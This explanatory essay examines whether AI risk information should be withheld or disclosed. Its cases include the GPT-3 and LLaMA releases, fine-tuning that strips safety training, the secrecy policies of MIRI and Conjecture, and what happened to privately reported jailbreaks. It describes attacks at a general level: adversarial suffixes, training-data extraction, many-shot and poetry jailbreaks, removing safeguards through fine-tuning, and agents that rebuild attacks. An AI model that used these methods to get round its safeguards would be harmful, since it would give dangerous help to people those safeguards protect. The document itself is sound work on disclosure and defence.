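OpenAI could also have kept the idea back for longer. Cottier estimated that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and that DeepMind delayed the paper on its better model by nine, both partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. He thought both delays had probably slowed the spread significantly, but didn't calculate by how much. He guessed that without OpenAI's papers, another lab would have taken about six months to make the same discovery, with a range of one to 18 months.

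Several labs built models comparable to GPT-3 before Meta did, and none made the weights widely available. Any of them could have ended the scarcity by doing so, as the Brown team did with GPT-2. But at this price few groups could build such a model, and most were companies with commercial reasons to keep theirs private. Meta shared its weights partly because of this secrecy. Its researchers complained in *OPT* that without the weights, outsiders found such models "difficult to study".

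The GPT-3 case shows that withholding weights can work for about two years when reproducing the model costs millions of dollars. Cottier measured how the models spread, but not how much misuse the delay prevented or what defenders did in the meantime.

### LLaMA lasted a week

Staged release had already failed once. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

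Meta's LLaMA was a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry who applied and accepted a noncommercial licence. Meta said the licence was meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, in Computing, reported that someone posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on 3 March. It was the first time a major technology company's private model had leaked to the public.

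Meta asked websites to take the files down for breach of copyright, and at least one copy on the code-sharing site GitHub disappeared. By then people had spread the model across several sites and made it run on ordinary computers. *Runaway LLaMA* describes a programmer who got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a laptop, and another who turned the model into a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech. The chatbot's creator said he had obtained the model legitimately, so preventing leaks would not have prevented this use.

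Meta did not see the leak as a reason to change its approach. It told Vice, for *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, that the approach balanced "responsibility and openness" and that it had shared earlier models in the same way. Those models had not leaked so conspicuously, perhaps because a model the size of OPT-175B is of little use to someone with one computer, whereas the smaller versions of LLaMA ran on a laptop.

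The number of people who had the files also mattered. OpenAI gave the full GPT-2 to a handful of partners under individually negotiated contracts, while Meta took applications from researchers worldwide. If each recipient had, for illustration, a 1% chance of leaking a model, the chance of a leak would be about 4% with four recipients and over 99% with 500. OpenAI had warned of this trade-off in its 2019 report. Vetting can't eliminate it, because even a very trustworthy group becomes risky when it is large enough.

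US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal called Meta's protections "seemingly minimal" in a June letter to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, which Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, and noted that its chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success. If he was right, Meta had less to lose from a leak than OpenAI would have had with GPT-3, so it had less reason to guard against one.

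The senators could point only to small harms. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. It would also write a message pretending to be from a son who was in trouble and needed money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The senators were more worried about what criminals might do later with a model that nobody could take back. Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*, reported that supporters of open research were more hopeful and expected the leak to push developers to build better safeguards.

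### Removing the safeguards

Later in 2023 Meta publicly released a successor, Llama 2, this time with safeguards. Meta had hired more than 350 people to help train the chat version to refuse harmful requests, and had spent months testing it. In October and November, five papers showed that these refusals, and those of OpenAI's models, were easy to remove. Each found that a little further training on harmful examples makes a model comply with most of the requests it used to refuse.

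Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, reported removing the safeguards from all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 each. They withheld the altered weights, the training data and their exact method. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, withheld the same things for the 13-billion-parameter version because others might misuse them.

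Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, acknowledged that spreading their method carried "a notable risk of potential misuse", but argued that open discussion would lead to better prevention. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, told OpenAI about their results before publication. They saw little extra risk in releasing their code, because even further training with no harmful intent can weaken a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024) later presented their results to policymakers.

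In the fifth paper, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards from a model whose weights were private. They used a service that lets OpenAI's customers train its models further on the company's servers, and had a success rate of up to 95%. Keeping the weights private had not prevented the attack, but OpenAI could still inspect what customers submitted, which Meta could not do after releasing Llama 2's weights.

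The discovery itself could hardly have stayed secret for long. Gade, Ladish and Lermen (2023) first described their work publicly in *unRLHF* on 12 October, the same month Yang's and Qi's groups published theirs. Zhan and colleagues followed in November and described Yang's and Qi's papers as concurrent work. The two Llama papers that withheld their methods share most of their authors, so the five papers come from four groups. But three of those groups reached much the same result within a month, a far faster rate of rediscovery than has been measured for software flaws.

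Gade and colleagues kept their altered model private, but hobbyists had already posted versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon without safeguards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Gade and colleagues compared their model with WizardLM-uncensored, the highest-ranked uncensored model on the site's leaderboard built from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. On a set of 520 harmful requests, the original Llama 2-Chat refused 99% of the time, WizardLM-uncensored 13% and their own model 2%. When they gave WizardLM-uncensored three attempts at each request, its refusals also fell to 2%. On this measure, an attacker without the withheld model needed only up to two extra attempts per request to get the same result. The withheld model's answers were also more useful, but anyone who simply wanted a compliant model could already download one.

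Withholding did little harm either, because other groups had openly published similar results, so outsiders could check the main claim without the missing details. This was unusual, since readers normally have to take a withheld result on trust. Lermen and colleagues also offered to share their test questions on request.

Gade, Ladish and Lermen wanted their work to count as an argument against releasing weights, and the conclusion was enough for that purpose. Interconnects' *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs* concluded from the run of papers that demands for safety in open models were nearly hopeless, but recommended that developers keep releasing the weights. Both sides accepted that the safeguards would not hold, but they disagreed about how much harm a model could do without them. This was hard to settle in 2023, and Gade and colleagues themselves wrote that nobody knew the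 full extent of what Llama 2 could do.

Fixing the weakness needed new research, and publication let other people start on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered dangerous material out of the training data instead of teaching a finished model to refuse. Further training on a few examples can bring back less if the model never learned the material. They found that filtering makes safeguards harder to remove, but it protects only models that developers train this way, not those already released.

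Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of the altered models circulating in 2026. Making them has not become harder. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which reviews all five papers from 2023, still describes safety training as shallow and cheap to reverse once the weights are public. The models people can alter are also far more capable than Llama 2, since the best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months. In 2024 a US government report concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that officials build the capacity to monitor the models and act if their abilities grew. Regularly counting altered models and the people who download them would be an obvious part of that monitoring.

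## What came of keeping safety research private by default?

Most of the researchers described so far decided whether to withhold a discovery after making it, but a few organisations decided in advance for whole lines of research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies how to keep future AI under control, was the first to do so openly. In November 2018, three months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, MIRI said it would keep most results to itself unless it expected a specific safety benefit from releasing them. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark of OpenAI called this useful, if only because it would produce data on the consequences.

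### MIRI's reasons

MIRI worried more about other AI developers than about criminals. It feared that its ideas for aligning AI (making it pursue the goals its designers intend) would also help them build more powerful AI, leaving less time to make it safe. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, compared two branches of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, which keeps track of errors but doesn't make a computer faster. Soares thought MIRI should publish its ideas widely if they were like that. Probability theory can't sort cat pictures by itself, but it was central to inventing the programs that can. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of idea MIRI would find, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

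He also argued that secrecy would help the researchers think. They had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. He thought outsiders would lose little, because half-formed ideas are hard to use. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

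Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and other researchers would miss its insights. He still predicted "a significant net speed-up" in MIRI's research.

An earlier case suggests that MIRI leaned towards caution. Before it published logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, it tried to make sure the theory wasn't dangerous. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, called that effort paranoid because the theory had no practical engineering in it. According to Soares, the theory had no practical relevance for people building AI as of 2018.

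### "Largely failed"

In 2018, nobody at MIRI expected the new research to fail soon. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that it had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had enough hope for it to keep it as their main project, partly because it was moving too slowly. Soares didn't know whether the team had done the work badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong.

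This seems to be evidence against the predicted speed-up but doesn't refute it, because the research might have gone even more slowly in public. Soares didn't list secrecy among the possible causes. It could still have contributed, since outside critics might have found a flaw in the theory sooner, but nobody can check that without seeing the theory.

At least one expected drawback didn't appear quickly, because some donors were evidently willing to fund research they couldn't see. Soares had thought donors would struggle to judge such work, but in 2020 MIRI raised over $6 million and skipped its winter fundraiser, partly because support was so strong.

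In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader asked for the working hours and general type of any project too dangerous to describe. A MIRI employee replied that fear of speeding up AI had led to the closed-by-default policy, but was not why MIRI published no full list of its work. MIRI also wanted the freedom to try odd projects without justifying each one. Some of the secrecy therefore had little to do with danger, even at a nonprofit with nothing to sell.

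The same employee, speaking personally, thought that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". The employee also thought that many ideas from MIRI's earlier work on the theory of agents, much of it public, had become foundational in discussions of the subject. The comparison favours openness but isn't a fair test, because the later project was a long shot and outsiders couldn't have built on it even if it had contained something good.

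Failed research can also save other people time if they hear what went wrong. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some areas nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried, what failed or why. MIRI announced the failure but kept the details private, so another group could spend years on the same idea.

With hindsight, the danger was probably smaller than MIRI feared. Soares had acknowledged in 2018 that MIRI's ideas would matter less to AI developers if existing methods were already close to producing very powerful systems. Those methods have since advanced very far without MIRI's help. According to the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, GPT-4 and its predecessor persuaded some staff that world-destroying AI might need few further ideas, or none. By then MIRI had made policy and public communication its priorities.

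A researcher who worked with Soares later said the team had feared that if it talked to other safety researchers, its way of thinking would spread through them to OpenAI and speed up progress there. The researcher concluded that the team hadn't had enough evidence for that belief and should have shared more.

### Conjecture's three levels

Connor Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 in 2019, later co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. Conjecture shared MIRI's worry but wrote much more detailed rules, which it published as its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The rules covered only information that could speed up the development of highly capable AI. They expressly excluded anything that was merely bad for the company's reputation, which partly answers the pretext problem.

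| Level | Who could know | What it took to open it up |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named people on a written list | Everyone on the project and the coordinator had to agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as the whole company | Everyone on the project had to agree, plus a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Already open |

Leahy was the coordinator and had access to every secret. Staff were to share secrets by word of mouth where possible and not reveal how many secret projects existed. If asked directly, they were to admit they were following a secrecy policy. A deliberate leak meant dismissal, even for senior managers, while honest mistakes were treated leniently. Conjecture also treated its interest in a published technique as a secret, because that interest might draw other people's attention to the technique, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

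The lists were kept short because each additional person made a leak more likely. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. For a project team of five plus the coordinator, it is 74%.

Short lists make leaks less likely, but the rules for opening a project risked keeping projects secret for too long. Anyone could ask to make a project secret, and Leahy needed a good reason to refuse. Opening it again required everyone's agreement. In the model of the heckler's veto described earlier, six people who must all agree will wrongly block a worthwhile release about 65% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because real colleagues talk to each other and correct some of their errors, but these rules would still tend to make secrets accumulate.

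It is unknown whether Conjecture's policy achieved its aims. In November 2022, four months after publishing it, Conjecture reviewed its first eight months as a company (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022). Leahy and colleagues reported that many people had praised the policy, but no other organisation had publicly adopted a similar one, and they knew of only one organisation that had done so privately. They didn't report how many secrets Conjecture had or whether any had leaked. A policy like this does little to slow AI development if the largest developers don't follow it, and Leahy and colleagues saw no sign of a slowdown.

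They also concluded that most of their work had made no meaningful progress on alignment, and resolved to publish faster, even if some of what they published was "stupid". They blamed over-polishing, which they had done partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment. The resolution didn't apply to anything covered by the secrecy policy.

Publishing did bring feedback. Ben Pace, a commenter on the review, had urged Conjecture to publish so that others could evaluate its ideas, and he wrote that its work had turned out much better than he expected. The anonymous *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, from 2023, found the same published research poor. But it could say little about Conjecture's new plan, to build AI that reasons in human-like steps, because Conjecture was withholding the details. It suggested showing these to a few trusted researchers.

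They had another objection, which applies to any secret organisation. Only Leahy could see everything, so his staff might not know whether the company was adding to the danger it was supposed to reduce, and would find it hard to object to projects they didn't know about.

### The chatbot Anthropic kept back

Anthropic chose case-by-case decisions over a blanket rule. A statement quoted in the forum thread *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?* describes weighing the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, with a formal review for hard cases. One of Anthropic's early decisions was to withhold a product, so its outcome is visible.

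Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it said it chose to use the model for safety research rather than release it because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared a release would set off a race between companies. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, by which time, it said, the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed.

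Anthropic's delay kept this kind of chatbot from the public for perhaps six to eight months. ChatGPT wasn't a copy of Claude, and Anthropic had withheld only the demonstration that people would love such a chatbot. Its researchers had published the underlying method in April 2022, in a detailed paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant with human feedback, and OpenAI had published similar work.

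Word of Anthropic's unreleased chatbot may have leaked as a rumour. Hao and Warzel (2023), in The Atlantic's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out after rumours spread inside the company that Anthropic was building a chatbot. If so, those rumours helped start the race that Anthropic was trying to avoid. OpenAI would probably have released a chatbot before long anyway, so the rumours may have brought the release forward by only weeks or months.

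Anthropic's decision is evidence of sincerity, because giving up the chance to be first in what became an enormous market is hard to explain as a commercial tactic. But the company's restraint lasted only until a competitor with the same technology chose differently. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, made worse because the competitor stood to profit.

### Should interpretability researchers publish?

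Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Safety researchers hope to use this work to detect, for example, models that deceive their users. By 2023 some of them worried that it would also show developers how to build more capable models. An engineer who knows why a component works can improve it deliberately instead of by trial and error.

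Interpretability research had already contributed to capabilities in at least one case. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers published a study of induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text. Later that year Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used a test based on induction heads to find out what a rival type of model lacked, then designed a better version. This doesn't show that interpretability contributes much to capabilities, because Fu and colleagues were already trying to improve such models and had other tests to work with.

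In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) thought the question had no general answer and proposed comparing how much each result would help alignment with how much it would help capabilities. Researchers would publish low-risk results widely and first show high-risk ones to a small circle of trusted people. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) supported interpretability research but didn't think all of it should stay public indefinitely. He wanted researchers from different organisations to share results freely within a network whose members had promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

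These proposals are more similar than they sound, since both accept a trusted circle for the riskiest work. Hobbhahn and Chan's version requires researchers to predict what a result might lead to, which Soares argued in 2018 is very hard. Soares's version depends on a large group keeping a promise, and Conjecture's arithmetic also applies to that group.

Keeping safety research private by default would hurt researchers outside the groups that share it. *Has private AGI research made independent safety research ineffective already?* argues that safety researchers without access to a private group can do little useful work. Secrecy would harm interpretability more than most fields, because much of its knowledge comes from small experiments. Leahy and colleagues found that researchers had many unpublished results that others could use. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed in a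 comment and added that academics often hold back partial results for fear that a rival will finish first. A secrecy norm would worsen this shortage of published results, which already exists for reasons unrelated to safety.

For most interpretability work, Hobbhahn and Chan's default of publishing seems right, because withholding results immediately deprives other safety researchers of them and the known boost to capabilities from publishing is modest. A result that plainly showed how to train much stronger models would be an exception, and both proposals would at first share it only within a small group.

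### What can outsiders infer?

There seems to be no public case of someone else publishing an idea that MIRI or Conjecture had kept secret. This is weak evidence about how long it takes others to rediscover such ideas, because an outsider who published one wouldn't know it was a rediscovery. Only the organization that withheld the idea could point this out, and doing so would draw attention to it. The lack of known leaks is equally weak evidence, since people may not know where a leaked idea came from.

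The benefits of secrecy are therefore almost invisible, but some of its costs are visible. Nonlinear, a group that helps start new projects, summarised an essay arguing that secrecy brings early gains while its costs build up slowly, so organisations keep it for too long. Corey Wood, who compiled the summary, objected that companies develop products in secret without obviously failing. Another reader, Florian Dorner, suggested that companies can use profits to judge whether their work is succeeding. MIRI had no such measure, and took about three years to conclude that its main project, begun in 2017, wasn't working.

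The best argument for secrecy by default is that nobody can make a published idea secret again. By the time a team realises it has found something dangerous, it may already have discussed the idea with many others in the field. The bird flu case supports this, because officials there tried to withhold work that many people had already seen. But the argument justifies keeping new work private only for the weeks or months it might take to assess it, not keeping a failed project's details private for years without explaining why they are still dangerous.

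An organisation could make its record easier to judge without revealing its secrets. It could publish the number of projects it has withheld, their cost and the date of the next review, much as the reader of MIRI's fundraiser asked. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each withheld document, a short code that doesn't reveal the contents but can later prove that the document existed. If someone else then published the same idea, the organisation could prove that it had the idea first, and everyone would learn how long the secret had lasted.

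## Were privately reported jailbreaks fixed before others found them?

Jailbreaks leave a clearer record than MIRI's unpublished theories because a researcher who has kept the prompt can try it again after the company announces a fix. In the best-known cases of 2023 and 2024, companies blocked or hindered the attacks researchers reported, but the underlying weakness usually remained, and other people exploited it again within days or months. Results have varied more since 2025. A few companies have built defences that stop unreported jailbreaks, while others have not answered the reports they received.

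A fix for a reported jailbreak can be partial or full. If a researcher reports ten prompts that exploit the same weakness, a partial fix blocks only those ten, while a full fix blocks any prompt that could exploit the weakness. Outsiders can't tell which kind a company has made without testing prompts that weren't in the report.

### Three warnings before publication

In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues, presented an automated way to produce jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots. The researchers had told the companies beforehand, but they published everything, including their code. They argued that the technique was simple, that similar ones had already appeared, and that any determined group would find it.

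The companies blocked the examples in the paper. Within days Zico Kolter, a co-author, gave a reporter new ones that still worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and said the team had thousands more. So the early warning gave some protection against people who copied examples from the paper, but very little against people who ran the code.

Waiting another few months would probably not have helped much, because in 2023 nobody knew how to fix the problem fully. In 2024, Zou and other colleagues published a defence that interrupts a model when its internal activity suggests it is producing something harmful. In June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison still wondered in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* whether Anthropic had ever dealt with this class of attack. The relevant work he found was Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic first described in early 2025, more than a year after a 90-day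 delay in 2023 would have ended.

The second warning concerned a way to make ChatGPT reveal text it had memorised from its training data, some of it personal information. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the method in the summer of 2023. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later, on 28 November. They had recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200.

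Nasr and colleagues distinguished between patching an exploit and fixing the vulnerability behind it. The vulnerability was that the model had memorised training text. OpenAI could refuse the prompt that extracted the text, but that would not make the model forget it. In January 2024, about two months after publication, security engineers at Dropbox reported that a variation on the attack got past the partial fix OpenAI had made in the 90 days before publication. OpenAI then blocked the variation too.

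Both warnings concerned weaknesses that several companies' models shared, and a report to one company doesn't protect the others. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Shayne Longpre of MIT, who led a proposal for better reporting, complained that people share some jailbreaks with only one company even though they might affect many. The third warning avoided this problem because Anthropic confidentially briefed rival developers and academic researchers before publishing the jailbreak, which used very long prompts, in April 2024. ITPro's *A new LLM jailbreaking technique could let users exploit AI models* listed Claude, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT among the models at risk.

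Anthropic expected others to find the attack independently, which was reasonable because another team had published a weaker, related attack the previous October. When Anthropic tested possible fixes, training the model to refuse such prompts only increased the effort an attacker needed. Screening and altering prompts before they reached the model worked much better, cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test.

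That is a large improvement, but Anthropic had not removed the weakness. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who tried 35 times would have slightly better than even odds of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can ban an account that keeps trying, so the true odds may be lower. There is no public record of what Anthropic's rivals did with the briefing, so outsiders can't tell whether the early warning protected their users.

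### Defences that don't depend on the prompt

The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (May 2026) sums up what happens when companies block jailbreaks one at a time: "Close one loophole, and another would open." People can disguise a harmful request in endless ways, but the answer is harder to disguise because it has to contain the dangerous information in a form the attacker can use.

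A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from written rules about which content is allowed. One classifier checks each answer while the model is still writing it and can stop it partway through. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and retrain the classifiers. A defence like this can stop a jailbreak that the company has never seen.

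In 2026, FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, tested such defences by using an AI model to combine known techniques into new universal jailbreaks. According to WIRED, it found 448 that worked on Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and 249 that worked on Google's Gemini, but none that worked on the models from Anthropic and OpenAI. All four companies could read the same published research on jailbreaks, so the gap probably reflects how much each had invested in its safeguards.

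A single search that finds no jailbreak doesn't prove that a model has none. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, to help with cyberattacks. Classifiers also tend to focus on the most dangerous subjects, such as biological and chemical weapons, so a model can resist jailbreaks on those subjects and still be vulnerable on others.

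Companies disagree about how useful individual reports are. Google has argued that disclosure programmes aren't the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. FAR.AI's results partly support this view, since two companies have evidently blocked a wide range of attacks. But the results don't show how much of that improvement came from outside reports and how much from the companies' own research.

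The evidence that private reports help is more direct when the finder and the developer work together. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies described two years of work by his team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The team found attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's classifiers, reported them, and helped the companies fix them. A team that stays involved can also test whether a fix stops prompts beyond those it reported, which a researcher who sends one email and waits cannot do.

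Outsiders can't see how complete those fixes were, though. The same is true of fixes made through the reward programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants must sign confidentiality agreements, and that Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. The public record may therefore be missing some of the best and worst results of private reporting.

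### Leaving out a number, leaving out the poems

Some researchers warned the companies and also removed details from what they published. How well this worked depended on what they removed.

In March 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al.) showed that anyone could recover a small part of some commercial models by querying them through the API. The researchers had told the affected companies first, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. The paper described the method in full but left out one number at OpenAI's request, the internal width of gpt-3.5-turbo. Three days later, Finlayson and colleagues, who had been working independently on a similar method, estimated the width at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

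The redaction failed almost at once, but this probably did no harm. A model's width is useful to competitors but of little use to criminals, so keeping it secret protected OpenAI's commercial interests more than the public. The width was also a poor choice of secret because, until OpenAI changed its service, most readers who wanted it could have measured it by following the paper's instructions.

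The two papers were very similar and came out three days apart, so both teams must have been working on the problem for some time. If Carlini's team had withheld its whole paper for another few months, the other team would probably have published first. Warning the companies early was useful because it gave them time to act before either paper came out.

In November 2025 an Italian team, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, reported in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* that models often answer harmful requests written as poems. The team's 20 handwritten poems succeeded 62% of the time on average across 25 models. The team published the idea but withheld the poems as too dangerous to release, and printed a harmless one about baking instead.

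In Bostrom's terms, the team withheld the data but published the idea, and the paper's results suggest that the idea is most of what a reader needs for this attack. The team tested 1,200 AI-generated poems, which succeeded 43% of the time, compared with about 8% for the same requests in prose. An attacker without the 20 handwritten poems would succeed less often, but could still do far better than with ordinary requests.

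The redaction didn't hide the technique, so other researchers can write their own poems and test the general claim. They can't check the headline figure of 62%, because it depends on poems they haven't seen and on how dangerous the answers really were. Independent replication would settle how much the redaction protected, but it isn't clear that any outside team has published one.

Bisconti told *The Guardian* that the team had contacted all the companies before publication and offered them its data, so the developers, at least, could have had the poems. At that point only Anthropic had replied, saying it was reviewing the study.

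### One jailbreak, seven developers

The most detailed timeline is for a universal jailbreak that Rich Barton-Cooper, a British safety researcher, found by accident. In August 2025 he was building a tool to help detect AI systems that secretly work against their users, and he planned to publish its code. On 9 September he wondered whether someone could misuse part of it. Two or three hours later he had a jailbreak that worked reliably on one model, and within about three days he had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried. He cancelled the release of the code.

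He began reporting the jailbreak to developers that month and later published a redacted account, *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* (Barton-Cooper, 2026). It gives results for 23 models from seven developers but leaves out the prompt. Safety institutes and affected developers can ask for the full version.

His test had 179 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. An AI judge scored the answers, and he counted only those with the highest score for being specific and useful. The table compares an older and a newer model from five of the developers, with extended reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

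| Developer | Older model | Successful requests | Newer model | Successful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | Muse Spark 1.1 | under 1% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 99% | Kimi K3 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% |

Four of the five developers improved their resistance to the jailbreak, though two of them still needed to improve a lot. Barton-Cooper thinks Anthropic's newer models resist it because of better safety training and outside filters such as its classifiers, which would also have stopped many other attacks. Meta's newer model blocked most of the requests before producing any answer. These look like broad defences that happened to cover his jailbreak, and the companies might have built them even without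 his private report.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address with screenshots of very harmful answers from Grok and received only an automated reply. At the time, he found Grok 4 among the easiest models to jailbreak. When he tested it again later, with reasoning switched on, only 11% of his requests succeeded, and the newer Grok 4.5 gave just one partly harmful answer. The safeguards had evidently improved, even on a model already in use, but xAI hasn't confirmed whether his report contributed. A company's silence is therefore weak evidence that it ignored a report, though the finder still can't tell whether publishing is safe.

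Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, independently developed and published a similar prompt that worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. OpenAI released that model in December 2025, so Barton-Cooper's approach probably didn't become public for at least three months after he found it. This is only one case, but it is closer to the illustrative rate given earlier, one rediscovery every three months, than to any rate measured for software flaws.

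The rediscovery isn't surprising, because every technique in Barton-Cooper's jailbreak was already public and only the combination was new. He published a limited account partly for this reason, and partly because he hoped the results would help defenders and alert the public. He still worried that someone might be able to rebuild the prompt from what he wrote.

His redactions left out information that would help someone designing a defence. He removed the jailbreak's six components one at a time to see which mattered, and found that removing one made almost no difference, while removing another nearly neutralised the attack on several models. The public version refers to the components only by number, so readers can't tell what either one was. Readers do have to take the withheld results less on trust, because an expert biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed some of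 the answers from Gemini and Grok. The expert found some of the instructions incomplete or scientifically flawed, but judged that the models had given extensive, usable detail on high-risk topics.

### What AI agents do to redaction

AI agents can now find new jailbreaks, as FAR.AI's did, and rebuild attacks from published descriptions. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used agents to rebuild 30 attacks in about 28 minutes each. Both abilities weaken redaction.

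Withholding only the code for an attack now protects very little if the researcher publishes a full description, because an amateur can ask an agent to write the code in half an hour.

Withholding the method itself should still work better. Fang and colleagues gave their agents papers that described the attacks in full, and the agents could also consult the original code for 22 of the 30. They didn't test whether an agent could rebuild an attack from an account as heavily redacted as Barton-Cooper's. But an agent may not need to if it can find a different jailbreak that works just as well.

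The value of keeping a jailbreak secret depends on the model. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok, so hiding one more would barely have inconvenienced an attacker who could run a similar search. When the same kind of search finds none, a universal jailbreak is rare and valuable, and keeping it secret until the developer responds could prevent real harm. Redaction is therefore most useful for the best-defended models, whose developers are also the most likely to act on a report. The case for publishing test results without the prompts, as Barton-Cooper did, is stronger for the worst-defended models, because customers and governments can then pressure the developer.

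Defenders can use the same agents. Fang and colleagues built theirs so that researchers could test new models against recent attacks without waiting weeks or months for someone to reprogram the attacks. If developers ran such tests before every release, old, published jailbreaks would be less useful to attackers.

### Reports that companies left unanswered

Some developers don't seem to check even for old jailbreaks. In 2025 computer scientists at Ben-Gurion University in Israel found that a jailbreak more than seven months old still worked on many of the leading models, Futurism reported. The researchers told *The Guardian* that when they alerted the companies, several didn't respond and others said jailbreaks fell outside their reward programmes. Because the attack was already public, further secrecy could not have protected anyone.

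A dispute that became public in December 2026 raises the same problem at Anthropic, a company with a better reputation. The researcher Dave Kuszmar, who had worked with the CERT division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the clearing house for software flaws, described seven ways to jailbreak language models. Two of them worked on Claude. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), he reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market debut in November, he tried one again and found that the same prompts still worked. He says his emails about it went unanswered.

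By November 2026, a general description of the jailbreak, which he calls Inception, had been public for almost 19 months. It appeared in the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, an April 2025 notice that warned that the jailbreak affected several companies' services. Christopher Cullen, who wrote the notice, credited Kuszmar with reporting it.

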